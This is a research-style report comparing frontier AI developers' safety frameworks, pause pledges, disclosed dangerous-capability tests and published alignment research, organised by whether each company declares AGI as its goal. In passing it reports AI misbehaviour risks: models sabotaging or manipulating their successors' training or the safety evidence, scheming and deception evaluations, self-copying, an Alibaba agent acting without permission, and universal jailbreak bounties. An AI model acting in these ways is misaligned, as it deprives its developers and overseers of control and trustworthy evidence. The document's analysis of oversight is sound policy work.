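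The last row avoids this problem by including only companies that promised to publish a framework. Among these, 75% of declarers and 57% of non-declarers did so, but one more framework from a non-declarer, such as Mistral, would cut the gap to four points. The row above limits only the non-declarers to signatories. Non-declarers come out ahead there because the row leaves out Tencent and Baidu but keeps the Chinese declarers that never signed.

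Declarers do better if only frameworks with capability thresholds count. Seoul signatories promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) finds capability thresholds in only nine of the 12 frameworks. The other three belong to NAVER, Cohere and Nvidia, all non-declarers. Outside China, six of seven declarers and one of seven non-declarers have published a framework with such thresholds (p = 0.03). With Chinese developers included, the figures are six of 13 and one of nine (p = 0.16).

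The first of these results would usually count as statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence than its p-value implies, because it is one of many possible comparisons and was chosen in light of METR's findings. NAVER and Cohere are also further from the frontier than most of the declarers, and Nvidia mainly sells chips. A company that doesn't expect to build the most capable models has less need to decide in advance when a model would be too dangerous, whether or not it wants to build AGI.

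### Companies that don't fit

NAVER, G42 and Cohere published frameworks even though none of them is a leading developer or says it is building AGI. The South Korean government co-hosted the summit, which may have made the promise harder for NAVER to ignore. But pressure from a home government can't be the whole explanation, because Samsung, also South Korean, wrote a framework only for AI on devices, and TII, which is from the United Arab Emirates like G42, hasn't published one.

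Cohere may have had a commercial motive for publishing its framework, because it sells AI to businesses that want to know how it manages risk. According to METR, the framework concentrates on problems such as malware, insecure code and illegal discrimination, which matter to those customers. Cohere kept its promise to publish, but the framework mostly covers risks other than the catastrophic ones the Seoul commitments were meant to address.

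Z.ai and Mistral hold opposite views of AGI, but both signed safety pledges in May 2024 and neither had published a framework two years later.

DeepSeek is the clearest case against the idea that the goal itself leads companies to make safety commitments. It names AGI as its goal but has promised no more than Tencent and Baidu, which don't. All three signed the AIIA commitments at the first opportunity, but they did not sign the Seoul commitments and have not published a framework.

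## What the published frameworks commit developers to

Developers that declare AGI as their goal have somewhat better frameworks than those that don't. We compared what the frameworks contain because a simple count would give a promise to halt development the same weight as a promise to filter out malware. The declared AGI developers' frameworks tend to be more complete, and several cover the risk of AI automating AI research, which none of the other developers' frameworks do. But the leading developers have been loosening their promises to stop if they can't make a model safe.

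### One risk, from threat to decision

Anthropic's current policy, for example, took effect in July 2026 and covers threats including AI that automates research. Anthropic fears that sudden progress in fields such as weapons, energy or robotics could threaten international security or upset the balance of power between countries. For now it looks for this danger only in AI research, partly because its models are probably strongest there and partly because faster AI research could quickly bring on all the other dangers.

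Anthropic would cross the threshold if it had a model that could replace its researchers. It would also cross it if its progress became twice as fast as it would expect without much help from AI, and twice as fast as its best sustained run without such help, measured over at least three generations of models. For this to count, automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly explain much of the increase, and the trend must look likely to speed up further. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that steady progress would not count, even if it would have been far slower without AI. It also said that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

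Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, specified how much computing power to use in drawing out a model's abilities, and required a sixfold buffer between the models it tested and the danger threshold. In October 2024 the company replaced these rules with a general duty to show that a model is far enough from the threshold. It argued that tests chosen in advance could miss new risks or be too cautious. The change is reasonable while the science of testing is immature, but outsiders can't compare a result with a pass mark set in advance.

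Once it crosses the threshold, Anthropic plans to do five things:

- Fund ambitious research on protecting its models from the world's best-resourced attackers.
- Keep logs of all critical AI development, and use AI to search them for suspicious behavior by staff or by AI systems.
- Assess Claude's tendencies systematically, partly by examining its internal workings.
- Find more weaknesses in its own safeguards than the participants in its bounty programs can.
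- Publish reports on all of this, subject to outside review.

Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are much harder to meet than its own plans. They call for a strong argument that a developer's models would not make any user, even one backed by a powerful state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The argument should also cover malicious employees, up to and including the chief executive. The recommendations also call for developers to consider that their AI systems, which may have done much of the safety research, could have manipulated the evidence. Anthropic's own plans describe the work it will do rather than how safe the result should be, so the company could complete all five and still have a model that falls short of what it recommends for the industry.

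At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. They need approval from the board and the trust only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models would pose much of the danger anyway.

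An outside reviewer must examine a risk report if it covers a model past the threshold and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge its conclusions. The reviewer receives a nearly complete copy and can publish disagreements, but has no power to stop a release.

### Do AGI declarers cover risks that others leave out?

METR compared all 12 published frameworks in December 2025. The table shows what it found for eight developers. Anthropic's row describes a version of its policy from before the company dropped its pause pledge.

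| Developer | AGI as stated goal | Risks covered | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Declared | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Yes | Development and deployment |
| Google DeepMind | Declared | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment | Yes | Development and deployment |
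| xAI | Declared | Malicious use (including weapons and cyberattacks), loss of control | Yes | Deployment only |
| Anthropic | Ambiguous | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, automated AI research | Yes | Development and deployment |
| G42 | Absent | Biological weapons, cyberattacks | Yes | Development and deployment |
| NAVER | Absent | Loss of control, misuse (such as biochemical weapons) | No | Deployment only |
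| Nvidia | Absent | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, large-scale discrimination | No | Development only |
| Cohere | Absent | Malware, child sexual exploitation, discrimination, insecure code | No | None |

Declarers and non-declarers differ most clearly on automated AI research. Four of the six declarers with frameworks cover it (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic and Microsoft), and none of the four non-declarers does. Anthropic and Amazon, which are in neither group, also cover it. With so few companies, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08, or 0.06 if Anthropic and Amazon count as declarers).

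Closeness to the frontier could explain the pattern just as well, since only very capable models can speed up a company's research. Declaring AGI as a goal also doesn't guarantee that a developer's framework covers this risk. Meta and xAI both declare that goal, but METR did not find the risk in either framework. The Future of Life Institute reviewed xAI in 2026 and also found no data on AI research in the company's evaluations.

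Companies that want to build AI smarter than people don't consistently give more attention in their frameworks to losing control of it than other companies do. Google DeepMind and xAI cover loss of control or misalignment, and Magic and Microsoft cover related risks, such as AI that copies itself. NAVER, which has no AGI goal, also covers loss of control, while OpenAI's framework has no separate category for it in METR's comparison. Since that comparison, Anthropic has added a category for it, with a threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly carry out sabotage, for example by manipulating how the company trains their successors.

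Anthropic's current list of thresholds also lacks one specifically for cyberattacks, although the company held back its Mythos model in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability. A framework can therefore understate as well as overstate the precautions a company takes.

METR looked for nine elements in each framework, including capability thresholds, security for model weights, conditions for halting and a schedule for testing. The frameworks of the six developers that declare AGI as their goal contain an average of 8.2 of the nine, compared with 5.8 for the four developers that don't. If the goal made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

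G42 is the exception among the non-declarers. Its framework contains all nine elements, as OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's do, while xAI's contains six. G42's threshold for biological weapons also resembles those of the American leaders. It covers help for someone with only introductory biology experience, while OpenAI's covers help for "novice" actors and Anthropic's covers help for people with basic technical training. G42 may be as careful as those companies, or it may have adopted what had become the standard format, as Meyer and Rowan's theory of organizations would predict. METR's checklist can't show which explanation is right.

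A developer can also get credit on a checklist for elements that may do very little. xAI uses numerical thresholds, which make it easier to tell whether a model has crossed one, but describes them as part of the procedures it "may utilize". According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI has no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a decision about release, so its thresholds are "effectively non-binding". OpenAI's thresholds are less precise but have clearer consequences. A model that reaches its "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too.

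### How outside experts grade the frameworks

The institute's 2026 AI Safety Index includes a separate grade for safety frameworks. Seven experts judged how well each company identifies risks, analyzes and evaluates them, reduces them, and assigns responsibility for them. Each expert could decide how much weight to give these four criteria.

| Company | AGI as stated goal | Grade for safety framework |
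|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ambiguous | B- |
| OpenAI | Declared | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Declared | C |
| Meta | Declared | C- |
| xAI | Declared | D |
| Alibaba, Z.ai | Declared | D- |
| DeepSeek | Declared | F |
| Mistral | Rejected | F |

Alibaba and Z.ai avoided an F without publishing a framework. The institute attributes their ratings largely to Chinese regulation, though DeepSeek operates under the same regulation and received an F. Developers that declare AGI as their goal received grades from C+ to F, so the goal doesn't guarantee a good framework. The grades can't show whether having the goal helps, because the institute did not grade Cohere, NAVER, G42 or Nvidia.

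The panel mainly criticizes the frameworks for having "weak teeth". It wants measurable thresholds, independent audits, and clarity about who can stop a release. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the company's assessments of severe risks. The institute could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release without senior executives' agreement. It credits Anthropic for committing to outside audits but criticizes its thresholds for being qualitative.

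The 2025 grading of all 12 frameworks was just as harsh, with a median score of about 18%.

### How the promises to pause changed

In its 2023 policy, as PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* recounts, Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. It has since revised the policy eight times:

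| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promises to pause training if safety measures fall behind |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Keeps the promise not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards; loosens the rules for testing; adds a threshold for AI research |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Splits the AI research threshold in two; drops a promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance |
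| 2.2 | May 2025 | No longer requires its main security standard to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Drops the promise to pause regardless of rivals; adds risk reports and a safety roadmap |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Revises the AI research threshold; adds that Anthropic may pause even when no commitment requires it |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
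| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revises the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Revises the AI research threshold again; allows Anthropic to limit fully unredacted risk reports to 200 employees instead of all regular staff |

Some of these revisions strengthened the policy. Version 3.2, for example, gave the trust a new power over outside review. But the company removed its most demanding promise in version 3.0, and people still disagree about how firm that promise was.

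Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, giving his own views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the company could always revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast", or making a commitment it could not back out of. One reader replied that Anthropic employees had told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy was binding and that he should hold the company accountable for it. If he is right, some employees made a stronger promise in conversation than the company had made in writing.

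Anthropic argued that pausing alone would achieve little, and it also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

Anthropic has replaced the old pledge with a promise to delay its work in two situations. If it is clearly ahead in building a model past the AI research threshold, it will wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has made a strong case for safety, it will wait until it matches them.

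These promises don't cover a close race against a careless rival. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a close rival tempts the leader to cut its precautions, so Anthropic's commitments lapse when it would be most likely to need them. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. Amodei went further in November 2026, writing that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he gave no threshold or test for deciding that.

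OpenAI kept its requirements but added a clause in April 2025 that lets it relax them if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Its 2018 Charter addressed a different situation, promising that OpenAI would stop competing with a careful rival that came close to AGI first.

Google DeepMind once wrote that it "would put on hold" further work on a model that reached a danger level before safeguards were ready. METR still found conditions for halting development and deployment in the version of the framework it examined in December 2025. In July 2026, however, the Future of Life Institute listed Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among the companies that had weakened or voided their pledges to pause, and urged Google DeepMind to reverse "the backsliding".

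The institute's reviewers called these changes a "moving goalpost" that had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several of the reviewers were already very worried about advanced AI. They were therefore unlikely to welcome weaker pledges, but their argument doesn't depend on how dangerous AI is. If a company can rewrite a threshold's consequences as its models approach it, nobody can rely on the threshold, including rivals that might otherwise have agreed to slow down.

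In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz describes a similar worry among outsiders, who ask why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. Pausing alone may achieve little, as Anthropic argues, but withdrawing the pledge may still have made it easier for others to do the same, as the reviewers say. OpenAI had already loosened its own promises ten months earlier, when it added its clause.

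Three of the four companies that weakened their pledges declare AGI as their goal, and the fourth, Anthropic, is ambiguous. We would expect this if the goal encouraged racing. But the institute did not examine G42, NAVER or Nvidia, so we can't tell from its findings whether companies that don't declare the goal have kept their promises better. Those companies have probably also faced less temptation to break them, since a promise to halt doesn't constrain a company until its model comes close to the threshold.

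### What happened when Anthropic met a threshold

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its AI research threshold. This was a rare chance to see how a framework works when a company reaches the danger level described in it.

Anthropic had been near the threshold for months. In its August risk report, it estimated that its progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures, according to Zinner. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models in use on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking that it had not.

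METR also spent 11 weeks studying the acceleration, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the speedup estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. This imprecision makes a threshold of exactly two hard to apply.

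Outsiders can't check much of the evidence either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators found most informative. The company explained that the information could speed up other developers. This is a dilemma, because evidence that one developer's AI research is accelerating may also show rivals how to accelerate theirs.

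Five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this claim partly on expected progress but did not specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Counting expected progress does have an advantage, because a company that waits for benchmark results will learn about an acceleration only after it has happened. Anthropic acknowledged in the same series of filings that it had once noticed an acceleration only afterward.

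The policy called for the five planned measures but did not require Anthropic to stop. Anthropic had largely completed one of the measures, the search for weaknesses in its own safeguards, in October. Its promise to delay if it is clearly ahead probably did not apply, since Amodei describes American frontier companies as rarely more than a few months apart.

It is also unclear whether the duty to seek outside review applied yet. That duty depends on a model crossing the threshold, and Anthropic did not think its newest released model had crossed it. Still, Anthropic had already let METR review the relevant part of its August report.

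Under the policy in force until February 2026, reaching a similar threshold would have obliged Anthropic to put the required safeguards in place or stop training more powerful models. It could still have revised the policy first, but only publicly.

Anthropic did slow down that month, though not because its policy required it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Amodei described the delay as a precaution, not a response to a security incident, and said Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Eadicicco reported that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making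 future models more capable. Amodei presented all these steps as voluntary.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day wait far too short. He compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks Anthropic is offering to slow to 85 when it should stop the car. He optimistically assumes six more generations of Claude after AI begins to improve itself rapidly, but the waits would still total only 12 weeks.

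The six-week training delay is a larger sacrifice. It could use up a substantial part of Anthropic's lead over its rivals, which a company that cared only about winning would be reluctant to give up. But Anthropic alone decided how long the delay should last, and it can resume training whenever it judges its security and alignment work good enough.

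## Disclosed safety tests and published alignment research

A capability threshold is of little use unless the developer tests its models against it and publishes enough for others to judge the result. Developers that declare AGI as their goal differ widely on both. OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclose extensive tests and regularly publish alignment research. DeepSeek has disclosed no dangerous-capability evaluations of its V4 model, and none of its publications count toward the main tally of research on extreme risks. Mistral, which rejects the idea of AGI, has also disclosed no such evaluations and has no publications in that tally.

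The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, published in July 2026, has the fullest comparison of tests. It covers what nine developers had disclosed by June 3 about their flagship models at the time. "No" in the table means that the company disclosed no such test, though it may have run one.

| Developer and model | AGI as stated goal | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks | Automated AI research | Deception or misalignment | Manipulation | Outside testers named |
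|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Declared | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 5 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Declared | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Declared | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 8 |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Declared | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | Declared | No | Benchmark score only | No | No | No | 0 |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3.5 Max | Declared | No | No | No | No | No | 0 |
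| DeepSeek, V4 | Declared | No | No | No | No | No | 0 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Ambiguous | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Mistral, Large 3 | Rejected | No | No | No | No | No | 0 |

Law may explain part of the gap. California requires large frontier developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments by the time they release a new model, while China has no binding national rule on testing for such risks.

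### How the leaders get from a test to a decision

Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.7 is an example of full disclosure. Nine biology experts and two chemistry experts tried to get the model to help with weapons. They found it good at pulling together published work, but weak at anything that required a new approach and overconfident about whether its suggested steps would work. Anthropic could not be sure the model was below the company's threshold for known weapons, so it applied stronger protections. It concluded that the model was below the threshold for new kinds of weapons, partly because Opus 4.7 did worse than the company's Mythos Preview model on two tests of working with biological sequences.

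Readers can follow that reasoning from the evidence to the decision, but other parts of the report are harder to check. Opus 4.7 solved 96% of the challenges in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and Anthropic acknowledges that nearly all tests of this kind are now too easy for the latest models. To assess automated AI research, the company gave the model a range of research tasks but did not base its decision on the results. It relied instead on the trend in its models' overall capabilities and on the judgment of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who drew on employees' experience of working with the model, so outsiders can't repeat the assessment.

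OpenAI's tests of whether a model can do AI research are more concrete. It tested GPT-5.5 on 41 real bugs from its own experiments and on 20 problems that had each taken up at least a day of its staff's time. The model did only modestly better than its predecessor, and OpenAI judged that the model had no plausible chance of reaching the "High" threshold for self-improvement. Google DeepMind used a public set of seven research tasks but left out two because they required internet access.

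Google DeepMind also studied manipulation by having people talk to Gemini. The odds that a participant would change a belief were up to 3.6 times as high as with material that involved no AI. That ratio was no higher than for the previous Gemini model, and the company judged it to be below its alert level. Much of the detail about these tests is in Google's report on that previous model. Google modified Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final round of tests but described the changes. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta released the same versions they had tested.

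Muse Spark without safeguards reached Meta's "high risk" level for biological and chemical weapons in the company's tests. Meta released the model after concluding that safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate or lower. xAI published test scores for Grok 4.1 but did not assign the model a risk level, so readers can't tell what score would have delayed its release.

Some developers disclosed unflattering results. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 was "slightly more misaligned" than earlier models in internal tests, though without evidence of severe problems, and xAI reported increases in deception and manipulation. A company that published results only to look good would probably have left these out.

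### How hard testers tried

A weak test can make a dangerous model look safe, so testers need to draw out everything the model can do, which is called elicitation. They can test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which developers have not trained to refuse harmful requests. They can also give the model more time, more attempts, or tools such as a web browser or hacking software.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta described using all of these methods. Google DeepMind described using tools, longer reasoning and repeated questioning. xAI described only removing safeguards. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral described no elicitation for the models in the table.

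The number of attempts can greatly change a score. If a model solves a hacking challenge 10% of the time, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.9¹², or 72%, in 12 attempts and 96% in 30. OpenAI credited GPT-5.5 with solving a challenge if it succeeded in any of 12 attempts, and Meta reported results for up to 30. Anthropic's 96% on Cybench is an average for single attempts. These figures measure different things, so they can't show which model is better at hacking. Success over many attempts is the better measure of danger if an attacker can keep trying unnoticed.

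The most direct evidence of danger would come from a human uplift trial, in which some people attempt a task with the model's help and others without it. None of the nine companies reported a trial with its current flagship. Anthropic ran two with its previous model, Opus 4.6, including one in which PhD-level experts tried to work out how to reconstruct a difficult virus. OpenAI has not mentioned a randomized trial since it released GPT-5. Panoplia Laboratories ran one in a real laboratory to measure how much AI models, including the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, helped novices compared with internet access alone.

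These trials are slow and expensive. Developers now release models every few months, so a trial's results may be out of date by the time they are ready. NIST, the US government's standards institute, is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft guide to evaluating uplift.

### Who tested from outside, and when

OpenAI named five outside organizations that tested GPT-5.5. Two were government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The others were Apollo Research, which checks models for scheming against their users or developers; SecureBio, which specializes in biology; and Irregular, which specializes in cybersecurity. UK AISI also tested Claude Opus 4.7 for hacking ability and misaligned behavior, with access to the model's full written reasoning.

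The number of testers is a poor measure of their independence. Meta named eight, more than any other company, but they included Scale AI, in which Meta bought a large stake in 2025. The Future of Life Institute found that Meta had not specified whether its testers were financially independent. OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay outside testers, though they say payment never depends on the results. OpenAI reports no financial ties to UK AISI or CAISI.

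OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave outside testers extensive access to their models before release, but only briefly. The longest any tester had was between two and three weeks. OpenAI offered helpful-only versions of its models, and Google DeepMind switched off the safety filters relevant to each tester's field.

The companies kept some control over what outside testers could publish. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had the final say on how their own reports described the testers' findings. OpenAI's testers need its approval to publish anything about the pre-release period. Anthropic's testers can publish after the company has reviewed their work and possibly removed parts of it. None of these companies reported letting testers freely publish their pre-release findings, which would be a more informative commitment.

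The timing of tests also matters because a company's staff usually use a new model before the public does, and a model that could sabotage research or copy itself elsewhere might do so then. OpenAI told the institute that outsiders finished testing only after broad internal use had begun. Meta reported that its outside tests were complete before broad internal use, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not specify the timing.

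None of the nine companies had commissioned independent experts to check the quality of its tests. METR's later review of part of Anthropic's August risk report comes closest, but it covered only automated AI research.

Some companies also pay members of the public to find weaknesses. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a new "universal jailbreak", a method that reliably gets past a model's safeguards, and OpenAI offered $25,000 for one that worked on five biology questions. xAI's program covers only ordinary security flaws, not the behavior of its models. The institute found no such program at DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba or Mistral.

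### What outsiders found in Chinese models

Chinese developers may test more than they publish. Z.ai told the institute that it commissioned no outside testing of GLM-5 before release but has internal rules for risks such as scheming and cyberattacks when its staff use its models. Alibaba disclosed an incident in which an AI agent acted without permission, and reviewers credited the company with handling the problem properly.

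Many Chinese developers release their models' weights, so outsiders can test them without asking permission. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it ran the model on cloud computers with the settings DeepSeek recommended. It checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's published result on a science test. CAISI estimated that the most capable Chinese models tend to trail the most capable American ones by about eight months.

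*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) examined a model from Moonshot, another Chinese developer that declares AGI as its goal. One test simulated an attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models and 11 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so a tester who ran the simulation only once would probably have missed this ability. The simulated network had no defenders, which made the attack easier than a real one.

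In another test, models tried to exploit 41 real flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. The most capable models gained the ability to run any code in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 never did.

Kimi K3 was less capable at hacking than the leading American models, but its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which are on in the public versions. Compared with those public versions, Kimi K3 may therefore offer less capable help with a cyberattack but be less likely to refuse.

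NIST (2026) found that GLM-5.2 appeared harder to jailbreak or hijack than other Chinese models with public weights. However, anyone who runs such a model on their own computers can get around its safeguards.

CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, and its interest in Chinese models goes beyond safety. Its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, included a "CCP alignment score" (CCP stands for Chinese Communist Party). But the British institute took part in the Kimi K3 assessment, and other researchers can check the browser test result because the test is public.

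These tests also came later than the ones American developers arrange before release. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 a month after Z.ai released the model. The Kimi K3 results appeared a week after the model became available, but four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights. A developer can't recall weights after releasing them, even if a test turns out badly.

Z.ai changed its approach in August 2026. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company withheld GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model. Z.ai also published the model's scores on two hacking tests, one of which was the browser test that the British and American institutes had used. According to the model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai ran the browser test with the model at maximum reasoning effort, allowed up to 300 rounds of interaction per task and blocked most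 websites to prevent cheating.

Earlier in the year, Z.ai had published a hacking score for GLM-5 only as a measure of the model's ability. Z.ai's two-week delay was short, but it shows a Chinese developer that declares AGI as its goal giving up some time for safety. The delay came too late for the July edition of the Index, which gave Z.ai an F for testing.

Neither Moonshot nor Cohere is among the nine companies in the Index. Cohere's safety framework has no capability thresholds, so it doesn't define a danger level against which the company could report results.

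### Grades for testing, and for transparency

The Index's reviewers gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral all received an F. On the grading scale, a C means "partial assessments" with little outside input, and an F means no credible assessment. One reviewer complained that companies define dangerous capabilities too narrowly and never discuss how they choose which ones to test.

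Most companies received lower grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) than they had half a year earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a B, Z.ai a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba a D. Google DeepMind's grade stayed the same, and only Meta's rose, from a D. The lack of uplift trials with current models, which one reviewer called "a big threat vector", may explain some of the decline. But a new reviewer had also joined the panel, and reviewers decide for themselves how to weigh the evidence, so small changes may reflect the graders as much as the companies.

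A second index, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), ranks companies differently. It scored 13 companies out of 100 on how openly they describe their models, including the data and computing power behind them. IBM, which doesn't name AGI as its goal, scored 95, while xAI, which does, tied for last with the image company Midjourney at 14. The five Frontier Model Forum members it scored (OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon) ranked in the middle.

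Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* does not show that IBM tests more thoroughly for catastrophic risks than OpenAI does, because it covers many subjects besides safety. A company can describe its training data in detail without checking whether its model could help someone build a weapon. The index shows that companies selling to other businesses are considerably more open than the rest. IBM is one of them, and its customers have practical reasons to ask how it built its models.

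Both indexes rate xAI as less open than other American developers that declare AGI as their goal, though the transparency index may understate what xAI now discloses. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, xAI shares no information about the risks of its models or its steps to reduce them. That finding was about Grok 3, and xAI has since published its tests of Grok 4.1.

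Developers that declare AGI as their goal also differed in their willingness to cooperate with the transparency index. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* lists OpenAI, Google and Meta among the companies that submitted their own reports. Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI did not, so the index's team prepared reports for them. The team also prepared reports for Anthropic and Mistral, which shows that a company can do well on safety tests and still decline to submit one.

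### Counting research on extreme risks

Testing can reveal that a model is dangerous, but making it safe may require methods that nobody has invented yet. The Future of Life Institute counted the technical safety research that each company had published from 2023 to May 2026:

| Company | AGI as stated goal | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Declared | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
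| OpenAI | Declared | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | Declared | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba | Declared | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai | Declared | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic | Ambiguous | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Mistral | Rejected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published 114 of the 127 items, or 90%. Google DeepMind led in 2023, but by 2025 Anthropic was publishing more than the other two combined. OpenAI's total fell from 12 to nine after several of its safety researchers resigned in 2024, but the drop is too small to attribute to their departure. At its early 2026 pace, OpenAI would publish 12 items again for the full year.

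Research counted if it could plausibly help avert large-scale risks from misaligned or misused AI. This includes work on understanding a model's internal workings, supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, removing dangerous knowledge from models, and testing for dangerous capabilities. The count excludes research on making models more capable and papers about models stating falsehoods. It also excludes the reports that companies publish with new models, so the tests in the report on Claude Opus 4.7 don't count toward Anthropic's total.

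The count gives a minor paper the same weight as a breakthrough. Some reviewers also doubted that the most popular approaches would work. One criticized reliance on interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, because "detection is not prevention", meaning that finding out a model is deceptive doesn't make it honest.

### What the count may miss

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, compiled the original list, which ran to July 2025. The institute's staff extended it to May 2026 and added xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral. The figures for the leading companies therefore come largely from one specialist's long-running project, while all the zeros come from the staff's later search.

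This kind of search, like GCRI's 2020 survey, could easily miss research in Chinese. Joint papers with universities are also a problem because the published rule doesn't specify how much of a paper must be a company's own work. This could matter for Z.ai in particular. CAISI notes that researchers from Tsinghua University founded the company, so related safety work might appear under the university's name. Z.ai's count is zero, although the institute's reviewers credited it with building some safety research into its products.

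These omissions would have to be very large to change the overall pattern. Even if the search found only one in four of Alibaba's papers, the true total would be 16, well below OpenAI's 28. DeepSeek and Z.ai would each need nine more papers to match Meta.

A 2020 survey by GCRI also supports this ranking of the American companies. GCRI rated DeepMind and OpenAI as active on safety and found no direct safety work by Facebook's AGI project. The survey used different rules and covered an earlier period, so it does not support the exact numbers.

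Company size doesn't explain the gaps well either. Meta and Alibaba are far larger than Anthropic, but Meta published about a fifth as many items and Alibaba fewer than a tenth, so adjusting for company size would widen the gaps. This comparison is rough. Dividing each total by the number of researchers who work on general-purpose models would be better, but companies rarely publish that figure.

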